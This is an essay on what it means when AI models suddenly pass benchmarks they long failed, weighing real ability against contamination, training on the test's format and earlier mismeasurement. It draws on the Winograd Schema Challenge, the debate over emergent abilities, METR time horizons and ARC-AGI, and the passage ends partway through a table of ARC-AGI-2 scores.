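# What a long-failed AI evaluation tells us once models suddenly pass it

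## What is a long-failed evaluation, and what could a sudden pass mean?

An AI evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do or how it behaves. Most evaluations are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare models. The score is usually the percentage of tasks that a model gets right. Every model fails some benchmarks for years, or seems certain to. Then a new model, or a new way of running an old one, raises the score from near zero (or near the level of guessing) to a high level within months. An early case is the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of working out what pronouns refer to, which models passed in 2019. The best-known recent cases are the ARC-AGI visual puzzles, the mathematics problems of FrontierMath, the expert questions of Humanity's Last Exam, and simulated company networks that models try to break into.

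A sudden pass matters for safety decisions as well as for ranking models. A developer may argue that a model is safe to release because it failed a test of some dangerous skill. That argument needs closer scrutiny if long-standing failures can disappear within months, or if they never fully showed that models lacked the skill.

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so high that it no longer separates them. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) gives a formula for d, the power of one question to tell models apart: d = φ(θ − c)(1 − z). Here θ is the difficulty of the question and c is the ability of the best current models. The function φ peaks when the two are equal and falls away on both sides. The term z runs from 0 to 1 and represents how predictable the question has become, through leaked answers or through training aimed at similar questions. The formula is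 an assumption about how tests behave, not a measurement. Under this assumption, a question that is far too easy or far too hard cannot separate the models, because they all get it right or all get it wrong. So a benchmark on which every model scores zero cannot distinguish models that are months from passing from models that are years away.

Contamination means that a model's training data contains test questions or their answers, exact or reworded. The usual defence is a held-out test, whose makers keep the tasks secret from developers so that models cannot have trained on them.

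Scores also depend, sometimes heavily, on how people run the test. The harness is the software around a model during a test, which controls what the model sees, remembers and may use. Elicitation is the effort testers make to get a model's best performance, through prompts, tools, settings, repeated attempts or fine-tuning (extra training on a narrower set of examples). *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) cites a reasoning program that solved 84.2% of one set of language questions when people prepared its input and background knowledge by hand. When an automatic parser prepared the input, the program solved fewer than half. The gap could mean that the program reasoned well but the parser was bad, or that people had been doing the hard part by hand.

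### Four readings of a sudden pass

A sudden pass on a test that every earlier model failed could have several explanations. The model may have gained the ability that the designers wanted to measure. The test may be contaminated, meaning that the model has in effect seen the questions. The developer may have optimised narrowly by training the model on many tasks of the benchmark's kind, which raises the score more than the wider ability. Or the earlier failures may have been mismeasured, because older models could already do all or many of the tasks but a clumsy harness, weak elicitation or an awkward answer format hid it. In that case, the pass mostly reflects better testing rather than a new ability.

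More than one of these explanations can be true at once. Ten points of a rise may come from a better prompt, ten from practice questions and the rest from real improvement, and the headline score combines them. But we should expect to see different evidence elsewhere for each explanation.

| Reading | Fresh version of the test, equally hard | Related tests | Work outside tests | Older models, retested with a better harness |
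|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real ability | Score holds | Scores rise too | People notice new uses | Still fail |
| Contamination | Score drops towards the old level | Little change, unless those leaked too | No matching gain | Still fail, unless they also saw the questions |
| Narrow optimisation | Holds in the same format, drops when the format changes | Small gains that fade with distance from the test | Little gain | Still fail, but improve after the same practice |
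| Mismeasured failure | Score holds under the new harness | Some had already shown the ability | The ability was in use before the pass | Pass, or close much of the gap |

Retesting older models is the clearest way to tell whether models have gained a real ability or the earlier failure was mismeasured, since a good score on a fresh test is consistent with both. The column on fresh versions applies only if the new test is as hard as the old one, which researchers often cannot ensure. Otherwise, a lower score may mean only that the questions got harder.

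### The Winograd Schema Challenge

Hector Levesque, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge in 2011 as an alternative to the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in typed conversation. *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, by Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern, describes the proposal more fully. A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ by a word or two, and the difference changes what a pronoun refers to. In their standard example, a trophy doesn't fit in a brown suitcase because "it's too big". Here "it" refers to the trophy, but changing "big" to "small" makes it refer to the suitcase. The name comes from Terry Winograd, whose 1972 thesis contained the first such pair.

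The pairing was supposed to make the test hard to cheat. The examiner picks one sentence of each pair at random, so a rule such as "choose the nearer noun" is right half the time, no better than guessing. Levesque and colleagues also wanted the sentences to be "Google-proof", meaning that a simple count of which words occur together in a large body of text would not give the answer. They planned to keep the test sentences hidden. They argued that a machine that scored close to 100% would be showing behaviour that we would call thinking in a person.

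The same paper rejects captchas, the distorted characters that websites use to keep out bots, as a test of thinking. A classifier trained on an enormous number of distorted digits might do as well as people, but the task would be too limited to support any general conclusion. The proposers did not expect a similarly narrow method to work for pronouns, but Douglas Hofstadter did. In a February 2011 email to Davis, which Kocijan and colleagues reprint, he predicted that engineers would find clever brute-force methods for this one kind of sentence without making progress on the problem of understanding.

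The Winograd Schema Challenge was held only once, at an AI conference in 2016, with a $25,000 prize from the speech software company Nuance. Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz, in *The First Winograd Schema Challenge at IJCAI-16*, report six entries from four teams. To win, a system had to score at least 90% in each of two rounds and come within 5% of human performance. The best entry got 29 of 60 questions right, or 48.33%. Unexpected punctuation in the input files had caused problems for one team's systems, and with corrected files two of them reached 58.33%. The formatting fault had lowered one entry's score by thirteen points, so its failure was partly mismeasured, but even the corrected scores were far below the pass mark. The first round used pronoun examples mostly from existing books and other texts, which are easier to collect than Winograd schemas. Since nobody qualified for the second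 round, the contest never tested any system on actual schemas. Commonsense Reasoning, the group that promoted the contest, later recorded that Nuance had stopped sponsoring it and that the prize was no longer on offer.

By then researchers were working on the published collection of 273 sentences. In 2018 a rule-based system that searched for supporting knowledge scored 57.1%, becoming the first to beat guessing on the whole set. Progress was quick after that. The main dates and scores below are from Kocijan and colleagues. They include results for WinoGrande, a larger follow-up test, and WNLI, a version of the challenge inside a popular suite of language tests.

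| Date | Test | Score | System |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Original 273 sentences | 63.7% | Early neural language models |
| May 2019 | Original 273 sentences | 72.5% | BERT, with extra training on pronouns |
| June 2019 | WNLI | 89.0% | RoBERTa, an improved BERT |
| November 2019 | Original 273 sentences | 90.1% | RoBERTa, trained on WinoGrande |
| November 2019 | WinoGrande | 79.1% | RoBERTa, trained on WinoGrande |
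| 2020 | Original 273 sentences | 88.3% | GPT-3, no fine-tuning |
| 2021 | WinoGrande | about 91% | T5, trained on WinoGrande and other tests |

People score about 92% to 96% on the original sentences, depending on the study. Machines had failed the test since 2011, but by the end of 2019 they had nearly solved it, gaining the last 18 points in six months.

### How much of the rise was mismeasurement or leakage?

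Some of the earlier failure came from the format. BERT, a language model from 2018, had scored 64% on the version of the test that shares its questions with WNLI, which is what a system gets by always giving the more common answer. Its testers had set it up to process the pronoun with one noun at a time and classify whether they matched. RoBERTa's 89% came from a different set-up, in which a blank replaced the pronoun and the model compared how well each noun filled it, using the word prediction it had already learned in its general training.

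Liu, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Precise Task Formalization Matters in Winograd Schema Evaluations*, tested both models in both formats, with 60 runs of each and varying training settings. Moving from the old format to the new one raised accuracy on the validation questions by 21.1% for RoBERTa and by 10.5% for BERT, so BERT had been better than its score. Format explains a good part of what a typical run gained, but RoBERTa still beat BERT when both used the new format. The gap between formats was also smaller when Liu and colleagues combined the five best RoBERTa runs, which scored 80% on the test questions in the old format and 86% in the new one.

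Leaked questions explain less of the models' success than one might guess. In *An Analysis of Dataset Overlap on Winograd-Style Tasks*, Emami, Trischler and colleagues (2020) searched the models' training text for sentences resembling each test question. For RoBERTa, they found some overlap for 252 of the 273 questions. The model got 91.7% of those right, compared with 85.7% (18 of 21) of the questions without any overlap, a difference of about one question out of 21. BERT showed a wider gap, with 79.2% right on questions with overlap and 69.5% on those without.

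Exact copies did little to help the models. Accuracy on the 29 questions with the strongest matches was no better than on the rest, although 26 of the 29 had a verbatim copy in the training text. This is probably because a copied schema is as ambiguous on a web page as it is in the test. A similar sentence with an unambiguous pronoun ("Tom could not lift Melissa because she was so heavy") helps more. RoBERTa's score of 89% on the WNLI test questions is also evidence against contamination, because those questions came from a collection of schemas that the organisers had not released before.

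### Practice on the format

The case for narrow optimisation is stronger. In *WinoGrande*, Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019) suspected that models were exploiting habits of the people who wrote the questions, so they built a larger test to find out. Crowd workers wrote pairs of sentences and other workers checked them, which left about 53,000 valid questions. The researchers then ran a program designed to remove questions with giveaway patterns. In each round, it trained 64 simple classifiers on RoBERTa's internal representations of the questions and discarded up to 500 questions that at least three quarters of the classifiers could answer. A question that such simple classifiers can answer probably contains a clue unrelated to common sense. About 12,000 questions remained, and people got 94% of the test questions right.

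A RoBERTa model trained on an older set of pronoun questions scored 83.1% on the original challenge and 58.9% on WinoGrande. Both contamination and narrow optimisation predict a drop like this on a fresh version, but the comparison is not clean because the filter had selected questions that were hard for RoBERTa in particular. The learning curve is better evidence. With 160 training questions, RoBERTa got 50.4% on the WinoGrande test, about the same as guessing. It reached 67.6% with about 2,600 questions and 79.1% with about 41,000. A person who knows what trophies and suitcases are does not need that much practice. Training on WinoGrande also produced the 90.1% on the original challenge.

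In *Back to Square One*, Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021) gave a model credit only when it got both sentences of a pair right, which lowers the score for guessing from 50% to 25%. RoBERTa's score on the original challenge fell from 89.71% to 79.41%. When they deleted the two candidate nouns, leaving fragments that no person could answer, RoBERTa still got 40.35% of pairs right, so something other than understanding was producing some of its correct answers. They also tested six models without training them on the task, using the questions that they could recast as a choice between the two special words. The best model solved 57.61% of the original pairs but only 20.83% of the WinoGrande pairs, below the 25% expected from guessing. They concluded that most of the apparent progress came from training on the task.

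That conclusion fits the models of 2019 well but is harder to apply to GPT-3. In 2020, GPT-3 scored 88.3% on the original challenge and 77.7% on WinoGrande with no fine-tuning and at most a few dozen examples in its prompt. RoBERTa scored only slightly higher after 41,000 practice questions. Elazar and colleagues note that GPT-3's training text included some of the original questions. Still, its WinoGrande score suggests that a larger model had picked up much of the skill from general text. GPT-4 later scored 87.5% on WinoGrande when given a few examples, according to a list of scores in *WinoWhat* (2025).

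### Did the ability reach beyond the test?

Results on related tests were mixed. Sakaguchi and colleagues found that training RoBERTa on WinoGrande also raised its score on COPA, a test of cause and effect without pronoun puzzles, from 86.4% to 90.6%. This suggests some transfer, though they warned that COPA might also contain giveaway patterns. Kocijan and colleagues looked at tests that asked models to pick the correct explanation for an answer, and found that models often failed to do this even when they had answered correctly.

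The most direct check came later, in *Solving the Challenge Set without Solving the Task* (Porada, 2024). Porada took language models that did well on Winograd schemas and gave them pronouns from OntoNotes, a collection of annotated ordinary text, and similar sources. Researchers had considered these pronouns easier, yet the models did relatively poorly on some of them. Porada concluded that the tests draw on overlapping but different abilities. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) reports experiments of this kind mainly on the Llama models, with evidence that the results extend to two other model families. So the models had gained a real skill at one sort of sentence, but it was narrower than resolving pronouns in general, let alone common sense.

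WinoGrande was meant to resist models until they had common sense, but they passed it within about two years. Kocijan and colleagues, three of whom had helped to develop the original Winograd Schema Challenge, found that many WinoGrande questions were not proper Winograd schemas. Some could be answered by word association, and at least one gave the answer away. They concluded that the original challenge was easy for people and easy to mark, as they had hoped, but was not an adequate test of commonsense reasoning. They had assumed that machines would need common sense to resolve the pronouns in its questions because people use it to do so, but nobody had shown this.

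This part of their argument holds up. Their further claim, that the models of the time had made little progress in common sense, has weaker support: examples of models failing at other things, and the experiments of Elazar and colleagues. Kocijan and colleagues acknowledge that those experiments focused on systems with task-specific training and did not address the more recent successes of models without it. The claim also doesn't cover later models. A model that passes the test may still have common sense, even though passing doesn't prove it.

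Kocijan and colleagues suggest replacing these tests with larger tasks, such as reading a long document and answering open questions about it, though they admit that these are harder to mark. They write that if they had required explanations from the start, they would probably now be discussing how hard those are to grade.

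## Were the jumps sudden, and could they have been forecast?

Scores on the original Winograd sentences rose by 18 points in six months, but a score can rise much faster than the ability it measures. Many tests give credit only when a model gets every step of a task right, so a model can improve for years while its score hardly changes.

If a task has 32 steps that must all succeed, and a model gets each step right independently with probability p, it completes the task with probability p³².

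| Success on each step | Success on the whole task | Average steps before the first failure |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.08% | 4 |
| 90% | 3.4% | 9 |
| 95% | 19% | 15 |
| 98% | 52% | 23 |
| 99% | 72% | 27 |

Raising the success rate on each step from 80% to 95% adds 19 points to the score for the whole task, and going from 95% to 98% adds another 33. On a test of 100 such tasks, a model that gets 80% of steps right would score zero about 92% of the time. The last column rises much more evenly, so testers who counted completed steps would have seen the improvement coming.

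Real steps are not independent. One very hard step can stop every attempt, however well the model does on the others. A model may also notice a mistake and try again. If the 80% model always noticed its failures and got one fresh try at each failed step, its success per step would be 96%, and it would complete 27% of the tasks instead of 0.08%, without being any better at first attempts.

### Emergent abilities and the metric critique

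This arithmetic was at the centre of an argument about "emergent abilities" that began in 2022. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. They plotted published scores against training compute, measured in FLOPs (arithmetic operations). On sums with two- and three-digit numbers, GPT-3 scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of compute. Its score then rose sharply at about 2 × 10²² FLOPs, in the version with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion did much better.

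One of their examples is Word in Context, which tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 did no better than guessing when given one worked example. Its developers suspected that the cause was its design, which predicts text from left to right, and suggested training a model of similar size that reads in both directions. Google later scored above chance with PaLM, a larger left-to-right model with 540 billion parameters and no major change of design.

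*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that most of these jumps came from the scoring rule. Suppose a model with N parameters gets a single token (a word or part of a word) right with probability exp(−(N/c)^α), where c is positive and α is negative. This probability rises smoothly as N grows. But if the scoring rule requires all L tokens of an answer to be right, the chance of passing is roughly that probability raised to the power L, so for long answers the score stays near zero and then rises sharply.

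"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether the jumps came from the scoring method, using GPT-3 family models on four-digit addition and two-digit multiplication. Scores jumped when each answer was marked simply right or wrong, but improved smoothly with model size when the same answers were scored by the number of wrong tokens. With many more test questions, even the small models scored above chance. A test of 100 questions cannot measure a success rate of one in a thousand, so some of the published zeros were low but nonzero success rates.

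Schaeffer and colleagues then turned to BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. Other researchers had hand-labelled the cases that looked emergent, and over 92% of these used one of two scoring rules. One rule required an exact match with the answer, and the other gave credit only if the model rated the correct option most likely. For LaMDA, a Google model whose outputs were public, Schaeffer's team replaced the second rule with the Brier score, which measures the squared error of a model's stated probabilities, and the jumps disappeared. They also produced new "emergent abilities" in image models by choosing a harsh enough rule.

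Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They reported that models' predictions of the correct answer were already improving at sizes where accuracy was no better than guessing. They also argued that a lack of partial credit could not fully explain jumps on multiple-choice questions, which have no intermediate steps to mark.

Later critics questioned the smooth measures. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) points out that a Brier score, where lower is better, can improve even if a model has learned nothing about the answers. On a four-option test with correct answers spread evenly across the options, a model that is always certain of option A gets 1.5 and a model that gives every option 25% gets 0.75, although neither model's output depends on the question. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, notes that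 the LaMDA result rested on three tasks. It also disputes that changing the metric removes every jump, and its counterexamples include modular arithmetic and phonetic transcription.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) raises a more practical objection, which is that people usually care about the all-or-nothing result. Someone who completes 31 of the 32 steps of a break-in has not broken in. And if researchers find the smooth measure only after the jump, it didn't help them predict the jump. This objection seems right to me as a point about forecasting, though it doesn't affect the mathematics of the critique. A tester who saw the success rate per step rise from 80% to 90% and then 95% could have forecast a good score on the whole task, but only if they had decided beforehand to record steps.

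*From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 book-length treatment of deep learning theory, adds that pooling easy and hard questions in a single score can also produce a false jump. It recommends trusting a jump more if it still appears under a different metric, a different prompt and a breakdown by question type, and if researchers can find a mechanism inside the model that explains it.

### What repeated training runs added

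Most of the results in this argument came from a single model at each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models hundreds of times from different random starting values. In one task, models trained to add numbers of up to 35 digits were tested on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the runs split into a group that could do this and a group that could not. The share of successful runs rose gradually with model size. A researcher who trained only one model at each size would probably have seen several failures and then an abrupt success.

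The models still fell into two groups when Zhao and colleagues switched to a continuous measure of error, so the scoring rule had not created the split. Each model either had the skill or lacked it, and the chance of having it changed smoothly with model size.

They found the same split on MMLU. They took Qwen2.5-0.5B, a half-billion-parameter language model, reset some of its last layers to random values, and retrained it 80 times on each of several mixtures of news text and MMLU questions. With 5% MMLU questions, most runs scored near 0%, well below the 25% expected from guessing, because they did not answer in the required format. With 10%, some runs stayed near zero and others reached 25% or more. Above 20%, every run scored around 25% or better. Much of this "emergence" was the model learning how to fill in a multiple-choice answer, much as happened with BERT and the format of the Winograd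 questions.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for the mechanism behind sudden jumps in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*. They used Pythia, a family of small models with copies saved throughout training, and compared ten random starts at each of five sizes. When the task was to continue a repeated sequence, some of the smaller models never succeeded, while all the models with 160 million or 410 million parameters did. In the run they plot, the probability of the right answer stayed very low for much of training, then jumped between one saved copy and the next.

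The leap coincided with a change in the model's attention patterns, which are computed by components called attention heads and determine which earlier words the model uses to predict the next one. Baherwani and colleagues copied the patterns of up to 16 heads from just after the leap into the saved copy of the model from just before it. This recovered most of the missing performance, so the earlier model already had nearly everything needed for the task, despite its low score. However, these models are tiny by current standards, and developers don't train a frontier model ten times to check whether its abilities depend on chance.

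### Jumps that come from a new training method

Trends across model sizes are of little use for predicting what happens when developers change how they train models. The clearest figures come from *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026), which analysed thousands of openly available models. For models with 13 billion parameters, it estimates that the best attainable score on the hardest level of MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU that depends more on knowledge, the best attainable score rose from 15% to 52%. Model size was constant, so something else must have caused the gains.

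Reinforcement learning probably caused much of the rise in mathematics scores. In this training, a model attempts many problems and a program rewards correct answers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the method has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where software can check answers, but is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm.

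Leaked questions could also explain part of the jump on MATH, since its problems have been public since 2021. Zhang and colleagues looked for leakage on a different mathematics test, the 2025 AIME, by checking whether models released after that exam did better on it than their scores on older problems would predict. Across 90 models the difference was positive but not statistically significant (p = 0.15). This makes a large effect from leaked AIME questions unlikely, but leakage could still have raised scores on MATH.

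Whether a new method helps can also depend on the model's size. Wei and colleagues report that asking a model to write out its reasoning beat ordinary prompting only at around 100 billion parameters. Training models to follow written instructions hurt performance at 8 billion parameters or fewer, and helped only at around 100 billion. A developer who tried either method on a small model would have given up on it, and would then have been surprised when it worked on a larger one. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* notes that a laboratory chooses when to introduce new elicitation methods. Its staff therefore know when to look for a jump, although outsiders may not.

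### METR's time horizon

Benchmarks with a maximum score are poor for tracking progress over many years. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, instead measures a model's 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, at which the model succeeds on half of its attempts. The model itself usually takes less time than the human.

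METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each model on each task six times, with software marking the results. Finally, it fits a curve to the model's successes and failures. In the notation of Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the curve is:

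log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t. The number α is higher for stronger models, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At the 50% horizon, p is 0.5 and the left side is zero, so log₂ t = α/β. This horizon is about 4 minutes for GPT-4 and about 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) gives 4 hours 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5.

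A model with a two-hour horizon has an even chance of success on two-hour tasks on average, but its chance on a particular task can be much higher or lower. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper, estimated that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues), put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. In a year, the horizon would grow a little over threefold at the older rate and about tenfold at the newer one.

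Even the faster rate does not by itself produce a sudden pass. Suppose doubling the length of a task halves a model's odds of success. To go from 10% to 90% on tasks of a fixed length, a model's odds must rise 81-fold, which takes 6.3 doublings of the horizon. That is about 23 months at the new rate and 44 months at the old one. If models go from solving almost none of a benchmark's tasks to almost all of them in a few months, the jump therefore needs further explanation. For example, models may tend to pass either all of the tasks or none, or a new training method or harness may have arrived.

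The trend is more certain than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the spread between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The analysis could not rule out that METR used stronger people to time the harder tasks, which might bias the trend.

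Nguyen and Fithian found that equal steps on METR's chart do not always represent equal gains. They estimated the difficulty of 228 tasks from the results of 26 models, without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. A model could therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with much less improvement than it would need to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold jumps. They see no reason to assume that tasks longer than those in the current set will follow the same line.

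The trend also doesn't cover every kind of work. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations for its update, and its staff judged none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### Forecasts against results

In the best-known test of benchmark forecasts, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned predictions for several benchmarks in 2021. The best model at the time scored 6.9% on MATH, and forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022 and a little over 50% by 2025. In June 2022, Google's Minerva, a version of PaLM with extra training on scientific and mathematical text, scored 50.3%. That was almost 38 points above the forecast for that date and about the score they had expected for 2025. The forecasters also underestimated progress on MMLU, but by less, predicting 57.1% when the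 result was 67.5%.

METR's original trend can serve as a more recent forecast. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Doubling every seven months, the long-run average, would have taken it to about 7 hours by November 2026. Doubling every four months, which *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (METR, 2025) mentions as a possible pace for 2024, would have taken it to 32 hours. Kinniment and colleagues report up to 27 hours for public models. They used newer and harder tasks, so the comparison is rough, but the seven-month forecast was too low by a factor of about four and the four-month forecast was nearly right. To choose the better forecast in early 2025, someone would have had to give one year of data more weight than the previous five.

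François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzles, also expected slower progress. Hacker News commenters quote his February 2026 estimate that models would saturate ARC-AGI-3 in about a year. He added that scores would rise fast if the big laboratories targeted the benchmark directly. Models did so about six months after its release, and Chollet said progress had been about twice as fast as he expected. An error of six months would matter to someone choosing when to repeat a safety test, though one commenter doubted it was much of a miss. The estimate is also hard to judge because it depended on how much developers trained for the test, which outsiders could not see.

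Forecasts have instead been too high when extended from benchmarks to ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared projected time horizons with data published by OpenAI and Google on their internal use of AI. At an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from METR's measurements were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The figures implied by *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid progress, were more than 100 times as long as either. The gap shows that even a good forecast of a benchmark score can be a poor guide to what the model will do in use. It does not show that the benchmark results were false, because METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, while work inside a company often lacks both features.

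### Estimating what a given amount of compute can achieve

*Prescriptive Scaling* takes a more cautious approach to forecasting. Zhang and colleagues ask what score a developer can expect to reach with a given amount of pre-training compute, meaning the compute used for a model's initial general training, once it has applied the usual further training. They do not predict the average model or the very best one. For each benchmark they estimate a boundary that 98% of models with that much compute should fall below:

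q(z) = y₀ + L · σ(a + bz)

Here z is the logarithm of compute and σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. The score starts near y₀, rises with compute, and levels off at y₀ + L. To test the method, they fitted the boundary to models from one period and checked it against models from the next, using four periods ending in March 2025.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Attainable score at 10²⁴ FLOPs | Did the boundary hold for later models? |
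|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following instructions | 83% | Mostly, with an early miss |
| BBH | Hard tasks from BIG-Bench | 70% | Yes |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge across subjects | 56% | Yes |
| MATH, level 5 | Competition mathematics | 54% | No |
| MUSR | Reasoning about long stories | 54% | Yes |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 42% | Yes |

For the four benchmarks marked "yes", the share of new models below the boundary was within two percentage points of the intended 98%. The boundaries also held for most of another 2,400 models, released up to March 2026. The main exception was again mathematics, where new models kept scoring above the boundary, especially those with the most compute. The method cannot be used to predict a better training recipe, and Zhang and colleagues say they would have to fit a new boundary after one appeared.

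The forecasts for the other benchmarks succeeded, but only modestly. Averaged over all six, the error in the share of models below the boundary was 2.2 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for a flat line that ignored compute. Each check covered only the next period and only amounts of compute within the range of earlier models, so it did not test whether the curve can predict the performance of a model larger than any before it. The boundary is also set to leave out the top 2% of models, because outliers are common in the data, and the first model to pass a long-failed test may well be in that 2%.

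## Did ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 fall to general reasoning or to training on similar puzzles?

In December 2024, a preview version of o3, an OpenAI model that writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers, scored up to 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of grid puzzles on which GPT-4o had scored 5% earlier that year. A harder successor, ARC-AGI-2, came out in March 2025, and the best models reached 95% on it about 18 months later. François Chollet had designed the puzzles so that nobody could prepare for them. Either models had become able to work out new rules from a few examples, or developers had found a way to prepare models for the puzzles.

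### The puzzles and the reasons for their design

An ARC task contains a few pairs of coloured grids, usually three, and the same unstated rule turns the input grid into the output grid in each pair. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new input, and gets credit only if every cell is right. Grids can be up to 30 by 30 cells and use ten colours, and the solver gets two attempts at each answer (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026, *ARC Prize 2025*). Language models usually receive the colours as numbers from 0 to 9. Here is a made-up example that fits on one line.

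| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| First pair | 3 5 8 | 5 |
| Second pair | 7 7 2 7 7 | 2 |
| Third pair | 9 4 1 | 4 |
| Test | 6 2 8 | ? |

The output is the colour in the middle of the row, so the answer is 2. Most real puzzles are much larger. Ten colours can fill a 10 by 10 grid in 10¹⁰⁰ ways, so guessing is useless.

Chollet, then a researcher at Google, published the puzzles in 2019 and defined intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills. High skill at a single task did not count, because a developer could get it from enough training data. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that Chollet set up with the entrepreneur Mike Knoop to run the tests and their contests, gives the board game Go as an example in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Every ARC task therefore has its own rule, and remembering the solution to one should not help with the next. Three examples are also too few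 for the statistical learning that neural networks usually rely on. The puzzles need no language or school knowledge, only ideas that children have by about age four, such as objects, small numbers and simple geometry.

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1* lists 800 public puzzles, half of them for training. The foundation keeps another 100 private for its contests. In 2024 it added a semi-private set of 100 for testing commercial models. This set is unpublished, but it could leak because the foundation has to send the puzzles to the companies' servers. Two people who tried the private puzzles scored 97% and 98%.

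ARC-AGI-2 has the same format as ARC-AGI-1 but combines more rules in each puzzle. People need about 300 seconds per puzzle, compared with 30 seconds for ARC-AGI-1. The foundation kept only puzzles that at least two members of the public had solved without training.

### How ARC-AGI-1 fell

GPT-3 scored 0% on ARC-AGI-1 in 2020. That year, the winner of the first contest solved about 20% of the private puzzles with a program that searched through combinations of hand-written grid operations. GPT-4o scored only 5% four years later, despite far more training, so just making language models bigger was not working.

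OpenAI then let the foundation test the o3 preview at two compute levels. The figures below are from ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), with its later revisions to the costs.

| | Lower effort | Higher effort |
|---|---|---|
| Answers sampled per puzzle | 6 | 1,024 |
| Score on the semi-private set | 75.7% | 87.5% |
| Tokens per puzzle | about 335,000 | about 57 million |
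| Cost per puzzle | $26 | $4,560 |

The last 12 points took about 170 times as much computing. ARC Prize could pay a person about $5 to solve a puzzle.

Progress was more gradual than the step from 5% to 75.7% suggests. OpenAI's earlier reasoning model, o1, had already done much better than GPT-4o. In the 2024 contest, small systems built for the puzzles reached 53.5% on the private set, and ARC Prize found that a large combination of contest entries that used little compute could score 81%. So by the end of 2024, both frontier models and systems built for the puzzles could do well on ARC-AGI-1.

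OpenAI had also trained the preview on 75% of the public training puzzles. When it released o3 to the public in April 2025, OpenAI told the foundation that it had not directly trained this version on ARC, though the model had probably seen some of the public puzzles. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that the released version scored 41% on ARC-AGI-1 at low effort and 53% at medium effort. On ARC-AGI-2, it scored 1.9% and 2.9%.

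The drop from 75.7% to 53% may have causes other than the lack of practice on ARC puzzles. The released o3 was a different model, had less computing power for each answer, and had extra training for chat, any of which could have lowered the score. At medium effort, it also failed to return an answer to seven of the 100 puzzles, which the foundation marked as wrong. At high effort, it answered only 37 puzzles and got 82% of them right, but these were probably the easier ones, because the answers that came back first were more often correct. The released model's 53% is more informative when compared with GPT-4o's score, because it is about ten times as high and was achieved without direct training on the puzzles.

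### How ARC-AGI-2 fell

Before ARC-AGI-2 came out, Chollet expected o3 to score below 30% on it, even at high effort. Commercial models soon scored far above that. When ARC Prize (2025) reviewed the year in December, Claude Opus 4.5 had the best score of any commercial model, 37.6%. The later scores in the middle column are from ARC Prize's running table, *Results*.

| Date | Commercial models, semi-private set | Offline contest winner, private set |
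|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2.9% (o3) | |
| Late 2025 | 37.6% (Claude Opus 4.5) | 24.03% (NVARC) |
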